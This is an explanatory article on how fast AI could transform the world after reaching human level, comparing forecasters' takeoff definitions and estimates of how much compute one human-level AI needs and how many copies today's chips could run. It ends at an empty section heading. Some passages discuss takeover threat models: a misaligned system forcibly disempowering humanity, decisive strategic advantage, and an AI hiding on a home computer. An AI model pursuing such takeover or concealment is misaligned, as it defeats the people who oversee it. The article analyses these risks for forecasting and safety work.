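# How quickly a capable AI could transform the world, and how much compute that would take

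## What is being timed, and from what starting point?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching people at intellectual work to having an overwhelming effect on the world. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability, or its effect on the world, grows after some stated milestone. Forecasters distinguish this from AI timelines, which concern how long it will take to reach the milestone. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a group that tests AI systems, forecasts when AI will be able to do AI research but does not cover what happens afterwards. The takeoff question is how long the rest would take once such a system exists, and how much computing hardware it would need.

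Published estimates of how quickly a capable AI could transform the world range from minutes to centuries. Some of that spread is real disagreement about technology and economics, but much of it arises because people measure from different starting points to different endpoints.

### From Good to Christiano

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the founding argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process repeats. The first system builds a second and the second builds a third, each better at building than the last (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics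 of Intelligence Explosions*, also works through the mathematics). Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. But his argument doesn't establish how long each round of redesign would take, which could be an afternoon or ten years.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three speeds of takeoff, which he measures from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula for the speed, which divides the effort going into improvement by the difficulty of improving. AI Impacts also notes that the criteria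 for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that anyone with economic statistics could apply. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test uses doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten years if the doubling time is one year, and about ten months if it is one month.

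A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is still much faster than current growth, at which world output takes about twenty years to double. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. An economy could go through both in well under a decade, which would count as a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme. A slow takeoff also changes the world earlier than a fast one would, because the economy is already growing very fast before the most capable systems exist.

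His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opened a long paper on the growth of machine intelligence, a subject he called "intelligence explosion microeconomics", by quoting Good's 1965 paragraph. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which tries to map the disagreement, places both men among those who expect an intelligence explosion. They disagree about what comes before it. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in capability around the human level, with no significant economic doublings beforehand and one project or a few far ahead of everyone else. Christiano expects the economy to go through complete doublings of about a year each, while many groups have comparable systems.

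Christiano reasoned that someone usually builds a worse version of a technology first. A somewhat worse version of human-level AI would already be very valuable, so it would transform the economy before the better version appeared. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological difference produced an enormous difference in what groups of them can do. He did not find it strong, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness at science, whereas developers constantly select their AI systems for usefulness.

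Economic history gives Christiano some support. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that each of the five doublings of world output since 1913 took more than half as long as the one before it, and that each of the four between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long. AI Impacts looked for cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only between about 10,000 and 3,000 BC. Output has not jumped that abruptly since, but no economy in that time could copy its researchers at will.

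Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause. A takeover, a doubling of world output and the arrival of superintelligence are different events, so each needs to be timed separately.

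### Three intervals

One interval runs from human-level to superhuman AI. Human-level AI can do any cognitive work that a human professional could do remotely. Superhuman AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom timed this interval, and an intelligence explosion would shorten it. The term now means an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less, the definition given in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

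Another interval runs from capability to large material and economic change, such as new factories, new medicines and an economy growing many times faster. Davidson calls the speed of this change "impact takeoff" and measures it up to a shift comparable to the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

The last period runs from capability to control over humans who resist. It ends when an AI system, or people using one, have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all others.

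Any of these can be short while another is long. Chan and colleagues accept that even if AI goes from human-level to superhuman in a few months, technology might not advance much faster, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. In Davidson's economic model, even an unlimited supply of thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology both stay fixed.

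The economy could also change faster than AI improves. If firms take ten years to adopt the first useful systems but only months to adopt later ones, several generations of AI could reach the workplace at almost the same time. A decade of steady technical improvement would then produce a sudden jump in the economy.

In Davidson's extreme case, AI takes control from humanity before it has transformed the economy. Regulation keeps AI out of almost all commercial use, so output statistics give no warning before a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve) forcibly disempowers humanity.

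The reverse is also possible. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, without an intelligence explosion and with capable AI spread among many owners. Material change would be extremely fast, but no owner would have enough of a lead to dominate the others. AI may also become superhuman at narrow skills such as hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, so a contest for control could begin years before the first interval ends.

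Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this accounts for much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. She argues that many people who are not especially worried expect human-level AI within a few years but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. To bring out the difference, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? People who agree completely about what the AI can do may still give answers as different as two and fifty.

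### The starting milestone

Every estimate of takeoff speed is conditional on its starting point, and forecasters have picked very different ones.

Davidson starts timing from the point when AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He concedes that 20 percent is "fairly arbitrary", but a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles might get AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy.

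The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts timing from an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI developer. Such a system may still be worse than people at choosing research directions and experiments, so the period being timed includes automating the rest of AI research. It ends with a superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which the best humans outperform the median professional.

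| Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 100% of them | about 3 years (median) | Davidson, for Open Philanthropy |
| AI could automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research | 100% of them | about 5 years (median) | Davidson, for Open Philanthropy |
| AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional | AI far surpasses humans at them | under 1 year (best guess) | Davidson, for Open Philanthropy |
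| Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Eli Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) |

Davidson can therefore use the same framework to estimate that takeoff lasts three years, five years or less than one. The five-year estimate is longer than the three-year one because he thinks research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks early, and by the time it reaches 20 percent of all tasks, it has already automated most of the research that speeds up its own development.

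Davidson's estimates are uncertain even when the interval is carefully defined. His 10th to 90th percentile range for the interval in the first row is about four months to 20 years, far wider than the gaps between his medians. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, so his figures are more useful for showing how the starting point affects the estimate than as current forecasts.

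A milestone within AI research can also come some time before one that covers all work. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel distinguishes AI that equals the best human AI researchers from AI that equals the best experts in every field. He expects the second soon after the first, because automated research would fit so much progress into a single year (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Someone who doubts that skill at AI research carries over to biology or engineering would expect a longer gap, even if they agreed with Patel about the research itself.

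Forecasts also depend on assumptions about human choices. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

### Compute

Compute means both computing hardware and the work it does. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the unit of speed is FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 AI chip does roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an H100 running continuously does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

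AI developers use training compute to create a model, by adjusting its internal numbers over and over until it performs well, and inference compute to run the finished model. Davidson mentions that developers had already carried out a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the daily figure for one chip gives about 35,000 chip-days, or 350 chips running at full capacity for a hundred days. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run needs more of them. Frontier training runs can now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. When a run ends, the same chips can start running copies of the model.

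Language models produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word long. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. A given model uses roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so we can convert FLOP into an amount of text, and text into an amount of intellectual work.

Better software lets the same chips achieve more, so Davidson measures effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In his illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. His estimate in the first row of the table uses this measure. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million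 times plausible. At one doubling a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take a little over 13 years. In Davidson's simplest calculation, where human investment alone drives progress, effective compute grew tenfold about every two years, so the increase took eight years. Letting AI help with the research shortened this to five years in his best-guess case, and varying the uncertain inputs across many simulated runs gave a median of three.

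Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* a share of tasks from AI that could *automate* them. Automating them requires both training such a system and having enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people doing the work. An AI able to perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them if the world's chips could run only one copy.

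## How much compute does one human-level AI need?

How many copies of an AI a stock of chips can run depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Analysts estimate this either from the text that existing models produce or from the human brain, which can do all the work in question on about 20 watts. Brain-based estimates don't depend on any particular kind of AI, but they are very rough because neuroscientists still know little about how the brain processes information.

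### The brain as a yardstick

Later estimates usually start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build another one, but a better design might need fewer. His figures likewise estimate what would be enough, not the minimum, and they assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

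Carlsmith gives most weight to a calculation based on how brain cells signal to each other. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through synapses each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the neuron that receives it, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He gets the same range by allowing 100 to a million FLOP per second for calculating whether each neuron fires. The compute needed for learning plausibly fits within this range too. The brain has other kinds of signal, such as slow chemical ones, but he doubts they would add much, because they are slower, less precise or less common.

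A second method starts from software that already does one of the brain's tasks. An image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. Carlsmith scales this up to the whole brain by guessing how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better people are at it. He gets 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and calls his guesses "very made-up". Similar calculations from the retina give 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP per second, depending on how much of the retina's work the software has to reproduce.

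He also considers physical limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so an ideal computer of the ordinary kind could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second on the brain's 20 watts. This isn't a strict ceiling on the compute needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations like FLOPs. He also mentions comparisons of how fast brains and computers move information. A rough one by Christiano suggests 10^14 FLOP per second or less, and one by AI Impacts suggests between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17.

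Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 percent.

### From brains to chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for a human-level AI. He thinks the lower estimates of the brain's synapse count and firing rates are more accurate, and that one FLOP per signal is enough, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

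Byrnes adds that simulating individual neurons is an inefficient way to reproduce what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, programmers who understood how the brain learns could write its learning method directly, without simulating neurons. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100. He doesn't justify that number, but his figure of 10^14 doesn't depend on it.

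An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Byrnes gave 75 percent odds that one PC with this card could run a mind as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years making the algorithm efficient. That standard is much higher than matching an ordinary professional, and much higher than the one forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had in mind. Yet their median estimate at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, more than 3,000 times the card's speed.

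| FLOP per second for one mind | Where the figure comes from | H100s for one mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 0.1 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 1 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 100 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith: less than 10% chance of needing more | 1,000,000 |

### Memory and bandwidth

The table assumes that running a mind requires only arithmetic. A computer also has to store information and move it to where the arithmetic happens, so Carlsmith warns against using his figures to decide which machine would be enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

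Language models have the same problem. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, must fetch the model's numbers from memory before it can multiply them. In the time a GPU from around 2022 takes to fetch one byte, it can do about 1,000 simple operations, so it sits idle unless it uses each number many times. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a model from arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data), network bandwidth and delays. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second.

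A synapse both stores a connection's strength and computes with it, so the brain has to fetch much less data than a GPU does. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of brains and computers, bases an objection on this difference in *Brain Efficiency*. He calculates that one GPU from 2021 has enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs together could hold the network, and they could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because each connection strength they fetch can be used for every copy.

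On Cannell's figures, a mind still takes about one GPU on average, about the same as Carlsmith's middle estimate, but the smallest system that can run any mind needs about 1,000 GPUs instead of one. That would make it much harder for an AI to hide on somebody's home computer, but would matter very little to a company with a large data centre.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that GPUs are poorly suited to imitating the brain. GPUs reach full speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons aren't connected, so a GPU imitating the brain would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter calculated that GPUs would therefore need to do about 10^17 operations a second to match a brain that does 10^14 useful ones.

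Byrnes replies that an AI needs to store what the brain knows, which may take far less memory than recording every synapse. He estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and guesses that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, facts and gossip as a person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit into about one gigabyte. He thinks this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 can read that much from memory 100 times a second. People also don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought, which is why a hint can bring back something they had forgotten.

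In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He didn't think this changed his conclusion, but he had assumed that the gaming card has 16 gigabytes of memory. Storing 100 gigabytes would need seven such cards, or two H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

As Byrnes understands him, Cannell also objects that the more tightly a network packs its knowledge, the more arithmetic it needs to use it. If so, GPT-3 should need more arithmetic than the brain for the same amount of thinking. But Byrnes estimates that the brain's language areas do about ten times as much arithmetic during one thought as GPT-3 does in one step of processing and learning. This comparison depends on treating one step of GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, which is hard to check. Byrnes's memory estimate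 has a similar weakness. If people can do things GPT-3 couldn't because their brains have so much spare capacity, an AI may need that capacity too.

### One chip or a large cluster?

Byrnes expects superhuman AI to come from a new kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's than to a language model's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level mind of this type, and even to train it. Once the algorithm first looks promising, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years.

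Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It has a fairly uniform structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. The same design later produced farming, science and computers, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. So at least one general learning method works without being redesigned for each new field. Byrnes sees many ways to improve on it, such as more neurons, faster thinking, stronger curiosity and copies that share what they learn. Extra neurons and copies need more hardware, but stronger curiosity doesn't. If 10^14 FLOP per second is enough for human speed, one H100 can do enough operations per second to run the same mind ten times as fast.

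Yudkowsky thinks far less compute could be enough. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably program a human-equivalent mind to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually get one to run on a 1995 home computer, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He doubts the first because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

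The cortex shows that a compact algorithm is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon. Researchers have tried for decades to work out what the cortex does, without success. The first working version might also be so inefficient that it needs a large cluster, and fitting it onto one card might take much longer. Byrnes answers that researchers try far more ideas on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might well find the algorithm first.

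He also expects language models to remain research tools, useful in the way ordinary software is, and never to become superintelligent. If he is wrong about that, large models may become superintelligent first, even if a much smaller mind is also possible.

Cannell thinks physics leaves little room for hardware to become more energy-efficient. He calculates that the brain uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy that a conventional computer of its size would need, and that GPUs use 10 to 100 times the minimum for their own computations. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about a million times less efficient than the physical limit, according to a passage quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell. That would let hardware improve about a millionfold after AI matched the brain. If Cannell is right, most of the possible improvement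 would already have been made by then, and takeoff would be slower.

One critic, in a discussion titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, objected that the brain uses thousands of molecules and ions for a single signal, which can't be close to the minimum. Cannell attributes this to synapses working with graded strengths, not just ones and zeros. He calculates that multiplying such quantities to eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles in any device that works this way. The dispute is therefore partly about how much precision the brain needs.

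Expert opinion doesn't settle it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* gives Cannell some support by describing axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals, as possibly close to their physical limit. But that article is about how small the parts of a brain can be, not how little energy they can use.

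Even if Cannell is right about energy, his argument bears more on future chips than on how many of today's chips a mind needs. Byrnes calculates that electricity for hardware using 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would cost only about two dollars an hour. Cannell also doesn't address how well the brain's learned methods suit modern work. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. He thought it conceivable that a mind the size of a crow's but designed for science would outdo people at science too.

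The history of language models gives another reason to expect large clusters. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as training compute increases, according to a summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On this evidence, a group with only a few chips would have gained little from these innovations, even though they made large clusters far more productive.

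Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same research. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that core learning algorithms, excluding the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018. To him this suggests that researchers quickly get close to the limits of a new method. If that happened again, a brain-like algorithm wouldn't need years of small improvements to become powerful. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

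Smaller systems catch up with larger ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Byrnes gives the example of GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A model costing $73 can now match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. But he attributes much of small models' progress to better data, including data generated by larger models, so someone usually has to build the large model first. If the pattern continues, superhuman AI will first appear on a large cluster and need far less hardware within a few years. Byrnes's alternative would require a method unlike the ones behind these trends.

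### Training compared with a human lifetime

At 10^15 FLOP per second, a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, which is about 10^9 seconds. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run known by mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. A calculation posted on the page *My picture of the present in AI* puts two newer models, Mythos and Spud, at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their top speed, using lower-precision arithmetic that makes each chip about twice as fast.

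The size of the gap depends on the speed assumed for the brain. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP per second, training Grok 4 took 5,000 times as much computation as a person's brain does in its first 30 years. At 10^17 FLOP per second, it took only five times as much. Those 30 years would involve more computation than any of these training runs only if the brain does more than about 10^18 FLOP per second.

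On most of these estimates, developers already have enough compute to train a human-level mind, if they had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, although learning might not split efficiently across that many chips. Even Cannell thinks that about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in a month for roughly a million dollars, if researchers understood what they still don't know about the brain.

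Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks. Thirty years is nearly 800 times as long, so this schedule is hard to reconcile with his claim that one gaming card would be enough for training. Either hundreds of cards would have to share the work, or the algorithm would have to learn with far less arithmetic than his upper bound for the brain.

A person learns one or two professions, while a language model learns from texts about all of them, so the gap doesn't show that language models are 500 times worse at learning than people. The figure of 10^24 also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out this inherited part by trial and error, but others think it reflects something like millions of lifetimes of learning.

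GPT-3 and people also learn from different material. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on about ten times as many words as an older person has encountered, but without the sights and actions that help a child understand what words mean.

We also can't tell from the largest training run how much compute a given capability requires. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers held back from much larger runs because they had found more efficient ways to improve their models. One was to train a finished model further in reasoning, which for a time brought comparable gains with a tiny fraction of the compute.

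AI needs far more computation for training, relative to a year of work, than people do. As Byrnes notes, raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Grok 4's training took about 16,000 times as much arithmetic as running a mind for a year at 10^15 FLOP per second. One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a brain as large as ours would ideally go on learning for millions of years, but people die long before that. A developer can also train an AI once and then copy it onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas human engineers have to be trained one at a time.

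## How many human-level AIs could today's chips run?

Analysts estimate how many AIs a stock of chips could run by dividing the chips' total computing power by the computing power one AI needs. They disagree about both numbers and about what counts as one AI. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that 10^24 FLOP per second could run a single very complicated mind, or 10^11 minds using 10^13 FLOP per second each.

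Most recent estimates therefore count digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of AI running time needed to do the tasks a person does in a working day. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person, or runs through the night, counts as several digital workers.

### Counts based on brains and training runs

The earliest counts relied on estimates of the brain's computing speed. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) put the world's computing hardware at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second or more. She divided this by published estimates of the brain's speed, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. The median estimate, 10^18, gave between a hundred and a thousand extra minds, about as many people as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year.

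Grace was asking about what is now called compute overhang, meaning chips already installed that new AI software could use at once. It looked small in 2016. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those chips provide about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second, a hundred times Grace's figure for all the world's hardware. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is a thousand times lower than the median Grace used. With these two figures, her method gives 20 million minds.

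A narrower estimate, common since 2022, counts only the copies a developer could run on the compute it had just used for training. If training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and running it takes 10^14 FLOP per second, the training compute would be enough for 10^16 seconds of running time. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year. But a training run of 10^30 FLOP would be 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's. Compute equal to Grok 4's training run could run about 160,000 copies for a year, or 16,000 if each needs 10^15 FLOP per second.

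Davidson counted tokens instead of brain operations. He estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and that the model needed about 10^12 FLOP per token. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second. He allowed ten tokens a second for everything one person writes, says and thinks, so the chips could run 300,000 copies of the model at once. He expected each new generation to multiply that number by ten, because a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run.

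Calculations of this kind give anything from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, depending on the year and the assumptions. Most treat an AI token as equal to a token of human thought. If an AI made so many mistakes that it needed 1,000 tokens for each human token, the same chips would do the work of a thousandth as many people.

### A million fast copies in 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how many AIs a leading company could run as researchers at the end of 2027. Dean expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by then and the company about 15 million. The company would use only 6 percent of its chips to run these AIs, because running more would leave too few chips for their experiments. He concluded that this 6 percent could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human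 thinking speed, or 500 words a second.

Dean's quarterly table has lower figures for the same period, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. That is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed by his standard. The summary's figures imply about 2.6 times as many total tokens as the table's.

Dean's forecast for the supply of chips has held up so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, slightly fewer than Epoch AI later estimated. His forecast for the number of copies is much more speculative. It assumes that the company, with AI help, will design a specialised chip that can read from memory 200 times as fast as an H100. It also assumes that AI researchers will shrink their best model to a fifth of its size during 2027 while making it far more capable. Dean called his division of the company's compute a best guess.

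### Epoch AI's seven million

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5, counting only tasks the model could already do. It estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI used about 44 percent of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. Epoch AI assumed these chips reached 5 to 30 percent of their top speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day.

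To produce a token, GPT-5 does one multiplication and one addition with each of its active parameters, the numbers in the model that it uses for that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day at around 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens in total. Epoch AI added 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, for a total of 20 trillion. Its median estimate from the two methods combined was 19 trillion tokens a day. This is at least plausible, since Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

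How many tokens make up a day's work? Epoch AI tried two answers.

People think at around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other answer comes from METR's tests, which use software tasks that researchers have timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could run 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

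Epoch AI's final estimate, which draws on both, is 7 million human-level AIs, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. METR's tests are the better guide because they measure finished work, but they cover only software. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure would assign to a person doing the same work.

Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI developers, but still a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The figure doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people, since most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all.

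### Why the brain method gives so few

Dividing the same compute by an estimate of the brain's compute gives a much lower number. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which is enough for about 100,000 brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second each. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 70 times.

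Part of the difference arises because the brain method includes compute for 24 hours of thought a day, while a digital worker's day lasts eight hours. If we count only eight hours of thought per brain-day, the chips could do about 350,000 brain-days of work.

The remaining gap is about twentyfold. GPT-5 does a day's work with 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on Epoch AI's median figures, while a brain would use 3 × 10^19 in eight hours on Carlsmith's. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP per second is enough to match a brain, the chips could do about 3.5 million brain-days of work, half of Epoch AI's 7 million. Alternatively, Carlsmith's figure could be right, and language models could need less arithmetic than a brain for the tasks they have mastered. In that case, the tasks they still fail may take much more, and the chips could run far fewer human-level AIs than copies of GPT-5.

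### From workers to researchers

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues applied Epoch AI's method to AI researchers. They took OpenAI's capacity to be about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by this average gives about 20 million researchers. They allowed for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

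The range assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher will need about as much compute to run as the systems of 2026. The first such AI could well be larger or need to think for longer, but the compute needed would probably then fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, but much of it comes from better software, which lets the same chips run more copies.

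Counting only output tokens also leaves out most of what a model processes. *Compute as People* quotes a passage from the RE-Bench paper saying that the agents took in about 29 million tokens during each eight-hour run, 58 times as many as they wrote. An agent repeatedly processes its instructions, its code and the results of its earlier steps. This text, called the context, greatly affects how many agents a chip can run.

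### A count for the whole world

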